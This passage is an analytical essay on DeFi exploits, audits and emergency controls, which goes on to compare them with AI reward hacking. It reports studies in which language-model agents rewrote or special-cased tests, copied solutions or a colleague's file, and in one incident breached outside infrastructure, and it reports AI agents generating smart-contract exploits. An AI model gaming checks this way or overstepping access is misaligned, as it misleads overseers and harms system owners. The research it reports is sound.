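This happened to Balancer, the exchange that attackers drained in November 2025. In 2022 the verification company Certora had proved that depositors' shares in Balancer's stable pools never added up to more than the official total, and that nobody could create shares without adding assets. Certora conceded in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) that these properties were "not strong enough" to reveal the rounding error behind the theft.

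Suppose a pool has 100 shares and 100 dollars, and a trader uses a series of swaps to extract 10 dollars. There are still 100 shares and nobody has created any, so both theorems remain true, but each share is now worth 90 cents.

The rounding error occurred when a trader asked for an exact amount of a token. The developers had predicted in a code comment that its impact would be "minimal", which was correct for a full pool. But these pools also traded their own shares, and a trader could owe shares until the end of the transaction. The attacker used this to take out most of the tokens first. The rounding error was then large relative to the tokens left, and after exploiting it the attacker could buy back the owed shares cheaply.

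Certora names two further properties that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back must never leave traders with more than they started with, and no operation may reduce the value of a share. For Balancer's next version, Certora proved the first property, but only for a simplified pool, because the full contract was too complex for its software. A simplified model that leaves out details of the arithmetic can hide small rounding errors.

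### What auditors were asked to read

In an audit, security specialists read and test the code, and they can notice that something looks wrong even if nobody has specified exactly what the code should do. Trail of Bits writes in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that it reported the rounding problem in October 2021, in another type of Balancer pool that used the same mathematical library. It could not tell whether anyone could profit from the problem, and marked it "undetermined severity". In September 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the library was outside the agreed scope. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write on behalf of OpenZeppelin that the earlier versions it had audited did not yet contain the flaw.

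Many projects that are attacked have already been audited. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) counts 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, of which 105 hit projects with at least one earlier public audit. The share of incidents that hit audited projects was 70 percent in 2023 and 29 percent in 2025. These figures are not failure rates for audits, which would also require counting the audited projects that were never robbed. If nearly every project with a lot of money gets an audit, most large victims will have had one, however much audits help.

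*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) records earlier audits in 68 of 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. In 46 of those 68, the attack went through something outside the scope of every known audit. In 20 it went through something inside the scope of an audit, and the other two were unclear. Beyer and two of these three researchers work for companies that sell audits, so they have an interest in blaming the scope rather than the auditors. Still, the 20 cases show that even code the auditors read is not necessarily safe.

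One of the 46 was the theft from Kelp DAO in April 2026. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), the contract that released the tokens "did exactly what it was designed to do". It paid out on a message that needed approval from only one signer outside the blockchain, and the attacker had compromised that signer.

### Someone with a switch

If the checks miss an attack, a person may still recognise it. A pause key lets its holders stop some or all of a contract's functions, and an upgrade key lets them replace its rules, usually through a proxy. Elem and Talmon identify 601 exploits since 2016 in which an emergency power could in principle have helped. Someone used such a power in 130 of them (22 percent).

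A close study of 52 interventions found that fixed groups of key-holders took about half an hour to contain an attack, while councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes. The average success rate, apparently the share of the money saved, was 38 percent for key-holders and 54 percent for councils. There were only nine council cases, and they may have been easier, so the difference doesn't show that slower responses work better. Votes averaged 88 percent, but there were only five cases, including the DAO fork and the Cetus recovery, where the money was already stuck.

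A pause cannot stop a theft that takes a single transaction, but it can protect what the attacker has not reached yet. According to rekt.news' *Balancer*, automatic alarms set off Balancer's emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. AMBCrypto estimates that this protected $19.3 million.

Older pools with the same flaw stayed open because their pause power had expired. The developers had planned this so that eventually nobody could control the pools. Elem and Talmon recommend letting such powers lapse only after milestones such as formal verification or a long period without a serious bug report. But Balancer's stable pools had been through formal verification, and the flaw went unexploited for years, so the pause power might have lapsed under their rule too.

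### Stealing the switch

An attacker who controls the emergency powers does not need a bug. Drift, an exchange on Solana, lost about 285 million dollars this way on 1 April 2026:

1. On 27 March, Drift reorganised its Security Council so that two of five members could make changes, with no waiting period, according to QuillAudits.
2. The attacker tricked two members into signing transactions in advance. BlockSec explains that a signed transaction on Solana normally expires quickly, but a feature called a durable nonce kept these valid until the attacker wanted them.
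3. On 1 April the attacker submitted them and took over Drift's administrative powers.
4. The attacker approved a worthless token as collateral, switched off the safeguards on withdrawals and drained real assets against it, as Four Pillars reports.

Drift told users the attack had not exploited any flaw in its contracts, according to The Hacker News (2026). Eisenberg had to spend money in the market to make his collateral look valuable, whereas Drift's attacker could change the settings.

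A stolen upgrade key is even more dangerous. An attacker with PAID Network's key replaced the contract's rules and created tokens at will, according to *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025). *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) reports that attackers used one compromised governance contract at Wilder World to install malicious code in eight others.

A waiting period before upgrades makes a stolen upgrade key less useful. A pause has to work at once, so it can't have a waiting period, but a key that can only pause the contract is less tempting to steal because the thief can't use it to empty the contract. The thief could still do harm, for instance by preventing borrowers from adding collateral while prices fall.

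Elem and Talmon compare such arrangements by their expected cost:

expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over all kinds of attack, of p × (t × d + b)

Here p is the probability of an attack, t the time needed to stop it, d the loss per minute and b the disruption the intervention causes everyone else. The standing cost is what users lose because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. Suppose an attack that drains 100,000 dollars a minute has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. Cutting the response time from 75 minutes to 30 saves an average of 0.05 × 45 × 100,000 = 225,000 dollars a year. If the contract holds 100 million dollars, that saving disappears once the faster arrangement raises the yearly chance of losing everything by 0.225 percentage points. Nobody can estimate a risk that precisely, and Elem and Talmon treat some of these quantities as aids to thinking.

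| Who may override the code | How quickly | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but the contract checks an invariant | Within the transaction | The programmers' choice of condition |
| The network's operator, applying the developers' conditions | Before the transaction takes effect | The conditions and the operator |
| A few key-holders | About 30 minutes | That nobody bribes, tricks or robs them |
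| A council with limited powers | 60 to 90 minutes | Its members and the limits on their mandate |
| Developers with a delayed upgrade | After the waiting period | That somebody will notice a bad change in time |
| Token holders or validators, by vote | Days to weeks | The majority |

StakeWise, a service whose tokens were among those stolen from Balancer, used an emergency power to recover $20.7 million. Its seven-member group destroyed tokens in the attacker's wallet and reissued them to an address that StakeWise's members controlled. The team then started a vote on renouncing that power.

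### Permission in writing

Written terms can cover things that a smart contract cannot measure. Ta (2026), in *Code and Contract*, reports that more DeFi teams now treat terms of service as part of the product. Code can enforce a collateral ratio but cannot judge whether a borrower has created a false impression. Terms can also settle who may act in an emergency and who bears the loss. Those questions became urgent in November 2025, when Stream Finance suspended withdrawals after a shortfall linked to an outside manager.

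An exploiter who sends transactions directly to a contract may never have accepted the terms on the platform's website. Platforms also write terms mainly to protect themselves. Balancer's terms make users release the platform from all liability connected with its contracts, but that release wouldn't help anyone prove that a trader had broken the rules.

Projects can also write terms that invite outsiders to help. A bug bounty rewards people who report a flaw before anyone exploits it. A safe-harbour agreement applies when an attack is under way or imminent and there is no time to report the flaw. SEAL, a security group that drafted a standard version, says it did so after attackers drained over 190 million dollars from the Nomad bridge while people who could have helped held back because they had no legal protection.

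Under SEAL's agreement, a project makes a public offer that anyone can accept by following its terms. Rescuers may take threatened money during an attack if they deliver it to a named address within 72 hours. In return, they get a fixed reward and a promise that the project will not pursue legal claims against them. The Robin Hood group had no such permission when it drained The DAO in 2016. Like Mango's promise, this one cannot bind prosecutors, but the project's advance permission could help a rescuer show that the taking was authorised.

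A thief might start an attack from one account and use another to "rescue" the money. The agreement excludes this, but it may be hard to prove when the accounts are anonymous. SEAL therefore advises projects to cap the reward at or below their bug bounty, so that reporting the flaw pays at least as well.

Balancer had adopted the agreement before its 2025 loss, with a reward of 10 percent, up to 1 million dollars per rescue. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, list 3.86 million dollars that outside rescuers returned. To be paid, rescuers had to give their legal names and pass identity checks. Those who had saved about 49,000 dollars on the Arbitrum network did not do this and received no reward. Some forum users feared that the checks would discourage future rescuers. Certora rescued another 4.1 million dollars but received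 no reward under the agreement because it was already working for Balancer.

The depositors faced a condition too, as they would have to sign a further release of Balancer from liability to collect their share of the rescued money. One of them asked why, since both the terms of use and the safe-harbour agreement already contained such a release.

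## What these cases show about specification gaming in AI

The rules AI developers write can also have loopholes, which the programs they train can find. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, a program tries many actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward should measure what the developers want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a case in which it did not. OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to spin around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Krakovna and colleagues described similar accidents as specification gaming in 2020.

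### Contract and training objective compared

An exploited contract and a gamed training objective have the same parts, though different people control them.

| | Exploited contract | Gamed training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the specification | Developers, usually once, before strangers deposit money | Developers, who can revise it between training runs |
| What searches it | Anyone who hopes to profit | The training process, and later the trained model |
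| What measures success | A balance, a price feed or a check in the code | Tests, human ratings or another model's score |
| What enforces the result | Validators, who confirm the payment | The training algorithm, which reinforces whatever scored well |
| Who can correct it | Key-holders, a majority of validators, sometimes a court | The developer, unless the model has already acted outside the laboratory |

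Smart contracts and AI systems are most alike in how their success is measured. A lender wants to know what collateral would sell for, and relies on a price feed because a program can read it. A developer who wants working software relies on automatic tests for the same reason. Both substitutes are accurate enough until somebody manipulates them directly. In the earlier lending example, the attacker's purchases raised a token's reported price from 100 to 400 dollars without making the tokens worth any more. Similarly, suppose a coding model writes software that passes seven of ten tests. If the model then rewrites the other three tests so that they always pass, its reward rises from 0.7 to 1, but the software is no better.

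Whether a shortcut pays depends on how hard the honest route is. Let q be the chance that honest work earns the reward, g the chance that a shortcut would fool the tests, and d the chance that a grader catches the shortcut and gives nothing. Training then favours the shortcut when

g(1 − d) > q

With g at 0.9 and a grader that catches four shortcuts in five, the left side is 0.18. Honest work therefore beats the shortcut on a task the model can do half the time, but not on one it can do a tenth of the time. Developers who train models on harder tasks need better graders to keep honest work ahead of shortcuts.

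The people and programs that find the loopholes differ more. People who exploit a contract usually know what its developers wanted and go ahead anyway, as Spalletta did when he wrote that he had exploited a bug. The boat-racing program had no concept of a race, and training had strengthened the moves that scored points. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* could ask what a programmer had known, but that question isn't useful for the boat program. It makes more sense for language models, which developers train on vast amounts of human writing and which can often state the purpose of an instruction.

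Such failures are usually much easier to correct in AI training than on a blockchain. Ethereum's developers had to persuade a whole network to move the DAO money, whereas an AI company can discard a bad training run on its own. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic discarded a run after its agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) had learned to game a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers. Cronos's rollback undid two hours of bystanders' payments, while a training rollback mostly wastes the developer's own time and computing power.

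That advantage disappears once an agent acts on other people's systems. In a 2026 incident that Phan and colleagues also describe, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company, Hugging Face. Reward gaming contributed to the incident. OpenAI could retrain the model, but that would not undo the breach, just as fixing splitDAO would not have restored the funds taken from The DAO.

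### The vase that nobody mentioned

Economists have long accepted that people can rarely write a complete contingent contract, which fixes the reward for every action in every situation. Rodrigues made the same point about smart contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend it to AI rewards, matching each cause of incomplete contracts to a cause of misspecified rewards. Limited foresight and the effort of covering more cases affect both. Just as a court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot verify, a developer cannot train a model on a goal that no known technique can turn into a reward. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate or to let a third party fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

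Its main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When somebody later puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, because its reward counts only boxes. A human worker paid per box would walk round the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it. The worker knows that the employer could charge them for the damage, fire them or harm their reputation, and would probably feel guilty as well. Law and custom have in effect added a term to the contract. Legal scholars such as Stewart Macaulay and Ian Macneil had made this argument about human contracts decades earlier, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought it into AI research. They conjecture that, to benefit from such unwritten terms, AI systems will need to predict what a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a penalty.

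DeFi is a useful test of the argument because many of its supporters wanted contracts to work without outside institutions. In several of the largest cases, people turned to institutions when the code failed them. Ethereum's users improvised a fork, Sui's validators held a vote, and Wormhole's backers went to the High Court in London. This supports the view that written rules alone do not protect the people who rely on them.

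However, the institutions did not fill the gaps reliably. Ethereum's users refused to rescue the frozen Parity wallets, and the Singapore court would not read a right to cancel into Quoine's terms. The judge in the Eisenberg case found no settled practice at Mango that could imply a promise to repay. An outside norm can fill a gap in a contract only if the community has such a norm, and people may start using a new technology before they have agreed on any. This is a serious problem for a proposal to have AI systems consult such norms, because those systems will often work in new settings too.

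The exploiters also show that understanding a norm is not enough. Most of them could have explained why depositors would object, but they lacked the second ability, or at least a reason to use it, because they expected to stay anonymous or to win in court. The attacker on Near Intents returned everything a day after the project claimed to have identified him. A machine cannot lose its reputation the way a person can, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building in something like the guilt people feel when they imagine an onlooker's disapproval.

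Their paper takes a more practical lesson from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores. An AI developer could likewise reward test results less strongly, much as a borrowing cap limits what anyone can earn from a distorted price. The developer would then give up some of the improvement that the tests do measure.

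### Tests that contradict the task

Researchers can now measure how often language models break rules that the models could state. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established collections and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if a correct function returns 4 when given 2, the altered test requires 5. Models were told to follow the description, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was faulty. A model could pass only by violating these instructions, so its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

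GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76 percent of the repairs to real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong. When the tests openly contradicted each other, it cheated on 54 percent. On short self-contained problems with one wrong value, the rate was only 2.9 percent. Some models edited the tests despite the ban, while others wrote software that recognised a test and returned the value needed to pass.

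Small changes in the set-up could make a large difference. On the short problems with openly contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a looser prompt and 1 percent under the strict one. On the software projects, strict wording reduced its rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the models hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate on the software projects from 54 to 9 percent, but hardly changed Claude Opus 4.1's behaviour. Smart contract developers who offer bug bounties similarly hope that people will report flaws instead of exploiting them.

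Phan and colleagues object that an agent given inconsistent tests may treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it, sometimes openly. A programmer who changes an obviously wrong test and says so has not deceived anyone. The objection weakens ImpossibleBench as a measure of dishonesty, but it does not excuse software written to recognise the test.

### Cheating that nobody had expressly forbidden

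CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in September 2026, avoids impossible tasks. The context of each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, but the task also includes a clue to a shortcut. In one, the agent plays a tournament in which competitors use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image file contains a pointer to a second file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but opening the second file counts as cheating. The designers left most prohibitions unstated because people at work rarely list every dishonest way to do a job, so CheatBench largely tests whether agents follow unwritten rules.

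Nine current agents, tested on ten categories of task, had overall cheating rates from 11.2 percent (Claude Opus 5.5) to 77.9 percent (Grok 4.7). Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and one model's score rose when it was asked for its own work. Written terms would probably have given Mango's depositors similarly incomplete protection.

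In one example, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After seven rejected designs, it looked for a colleague's submission. According to the summary of its reasoning, using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities, "so I shouldn't look at or copy it", but its next command opened the colleague's file.

That is a single case, and a sentence in a reasoning summary doesn't prove what caused the next action. Still, the model stated the relevant norm without being given it, and then acted against it. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat any less. Today's models appear to have much of the first ability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for but often fail at the second, so they resemble the human exploiters more than the boat-racing program did.

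Some of the cheating may come from doubt about what the task allows. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess assignment to ask for chess ability against "other players" instead of victory over the best chess algorithms. An agent told to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think it is allowed to use one. The software around a model, known as its harness, also affects how often the model cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6 percent of the time with its own company's harness and 96.6 percent with a general one.

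### A shortcut that newer models stopped taking

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) looked for cheating in 3,810 runs that had passed ordinary tests of AI agents. It recorded a violation only when there was evidence that the agent had bypassed the evaluation, had done so knowingly, and had affected or tried to affect its grade. A wrong answer that passed a weak test did not count. These conditions resemble those for fraud, and the third is close to the materiality that American prosecutors must prove in fraud cases.

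On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In many of the violations, the model looked up the official solution in the project's stored history. The researchers did not test all the models under identical conditions, so the figures are only a rough guide to the trend. But the drop is too large to dismiss, and on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67 to 11 percent.

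CheatBench suggests that the improvement does not extend to every kind of task. In its software category, which also tests whether agents seek out an existing fix, Fable 5.1 scored 10 percent and GPT-6 Astra zero, much as in the other study. In mathematical research, where the shortcut was a planted proof, they scored 92 and 90 percent. Perhaps their developers trained them out of one well-known shortcut without giving them a general reluctance to take shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a test with flaws planted in 21 games, likewise found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

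Repairs to the tests could be just as narrow. Luo and colleagues describe a patch that blocked the recorded route to a protected answer but left another open. The DAO's developers made the same kind of mistake when they fixed the function that paid rewards but left splitDAO exposed. To catch such gaps, Luo and colleagues let agents make new attempts at the repaired task and judged the new passes by the original standard. No attempt reached the protected answers after the final patches, but they ran this check on only three cases.

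All these rates depend on what opportunities the researchers provided and what they counted, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns against pooling them. It treats one comparison within a family of models as suggestive. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extra reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9 percent of its tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6 percent. This fits the idea that optimising harder for a reward produces more gaming, but one pair of models cannot establish it.

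### AI agents that look for contract exploits

Asking an AI agent to find a way to take a smart contract's money is asking it to game a specification. Researchers have tested how well agents do this on simulated copies of blockchains, so that nobody lost anything. The tests check whether the agent's balance rises, but this scoring rule is also a specification that an agent could game. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, had to tell their agents that gifts of tokens to their own test contract would not count as profit.

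The A1 system gave six language models tools to read contracts and test transactions. Together, the models reproduced 26 of 36 past exploits. On an established set of 27 of those cases, A1 succeeded in 63 percent, compared with 37 percent for an older automatic tool. The average cost of an attempt ranged from 1 cent to $3.59, depending on the model. The simulated exploits took $9.33 million in total, including $8.59 million from Uranium Finance, the exchange that Spalletta emptied in 2021. The models that reproduced the Uranium attack had training data up to June 2024, so they may have learned from published accounts of it.

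Xiao, Killian and colleagues addressed that problem in *Smart Contracts*, a December 2025 report for Anthropic. Their test, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, given eight attempts at each contract, exploited 207 of them. Three models together exploited 19, or 56 percent, of the contracts that people had exploited after the models' training data ended, taking $4.6 million in simulated money. Two contracts supplied 92 percent of that sum, so the total depends more on how much those contracts held than on the models' skill.

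The team also ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new, profitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $109 per flaw. The profit was small, but the search didn't require a skilled human attacker.

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. It tests both defence and attack, using 120 flaws from 40 past audit competitions. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that, in the benchmark's headline results, the best agent detected 45.6 percent of the flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset. The paper points out that about 36 of the 40 competitions were old enough for the models to have seen the answers. In its own study of 22 newer incidents, the best agent detected 65 percent,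 but none of 110 attempts produced a complete, profitable exploit.

This seems to conflict with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent cases. At least part of the gap comes from the test conditions. SCONE-bench gave agents background data, ample starting funds and a tool for finding trading routes, while Peng and colleagues made agents assemble what they needed without hints. Both teams also had commercial ties to the subject. Anthropic sells AI models, and two of the three critics had ties to BlockSec, which sells security services.

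Later results have made the more sceptical reading outdated. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reran SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported that year (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated takings had doubled every 0.7 months, though a trend based on a few models and a dozen contracts could easily change. The test also used only contracts that somebody had already exploited, so it does not show how often such a model would find a flaw in a contract picked at random.

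### Flaws that survived because few people looked

A long record without a theft is stronger evidence that a contract is safe if many capable people have read the code. Suppose each reader has a 5 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw. The chance that it remains undiscovered is 0.95³, or 86 percent, after three readers, and less than 1 percent after a hundred. A contract can have only three readers in five years, and an AI agent can then read it 97 more times in an afternoon. However, repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same things, so they count for less than readings by separate people.

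Few people looked for such flaws because the search was expensive. If a human reviewer charged $5,000 per contract, reading the 2,849 contracts in Anthropic's scan would have cost over $14 million and, at the same rate of success, turned up two flaws worth less than $4,000 together. At $1.22 per contract, the search covers its costs. Szabo's condition that breaking into the machine should cost more than the till holds therefore becomes harder to meet for every contract, including those that were once too small to bother with.

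Attackers appear to be turning to older code. CertiK counted 73 exploits of contracts at least a year old in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to LCX. Some of that rise reflects an increase in hacks of all kinds. A CertiK investigator also concedes that it is hard to prove whether an attacker used AI. DL News reports that several researchers suspected AI in the exploit of Truebit, whose code was more than five years old. Cheng and colleagues later found that two Anthropic models could exploit Truebit in simulation, which makes the suspicion plausible but does not confirm it.

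Keeping a contract's source code secret offers little protection. As *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) notes, most blockchains cannot hide a contract's binary code, and although bytecode is hard to read, a program that can read it removes much of that protection.

Developers can run the same agents before they deploy a contract. They have the advantage at that stage because they need to check only one program, know what they meant it to do, and can still change it. After deployment, the attacker has the advantage. Gervais and Zhou estimate that someone hunting for flaws would break even on contracts holding about $6,000 if they stole the money, but would need about $60,000 if they reported the flaw for a bounty. If one contract in a thousand has a suitable flaw, each attempt costs $3.59, and 63 percent of attempts on flawed contracts succeed, then each success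 costs about $3.59 × 1,000 / 0.63 = $5,700, which is close to the first figure. The second figure is ten times higher because the customary bounty is a tenth of the money. Projects could narrow that gap by paying higher bounties or scanning their own contracts.

An expert quoted by DL News says that "audited once" is no longer a serious security model, and recommends continuous screening. Gizmodo reports that Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security firm OpenZeppelin, has told people he considers all of DeFi unsafe. His warning is fair for large contracts whose main evidence of safety is their age, but too sweeping for a contract as short and widely studied as WETH. Elem and Talmon's suggestion that emergency powers might lapse after a long quiet period now looks riskier, since the quiet may only mean that nobody had searched properly.

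AI developers face a similar problem with their own tests. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and followed up fewer of those they found. A loophole that did no harm for years can start to distort results when a more capable model arrives, even if the test hasn't changed. But its maintainers can fix the test and run it again.

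Many contracts have nobody to do the same. Anthropic's agents found a new flaw in each of two contracts, but its team could not reach the developers of either. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in one. Somebody else independently found the flaw in the other four days after the agents did, and took about $1,000. The security expert Bruce Schneier responds to the same research in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, published on Schneier on Security, by arguing that a human process is itself a security feature. A clerk who can refuse an absurd withdrawal protects depositors even from a flaw that nobody has found yet, although an attacker can also fool people, as happened with Drift's key-holders.
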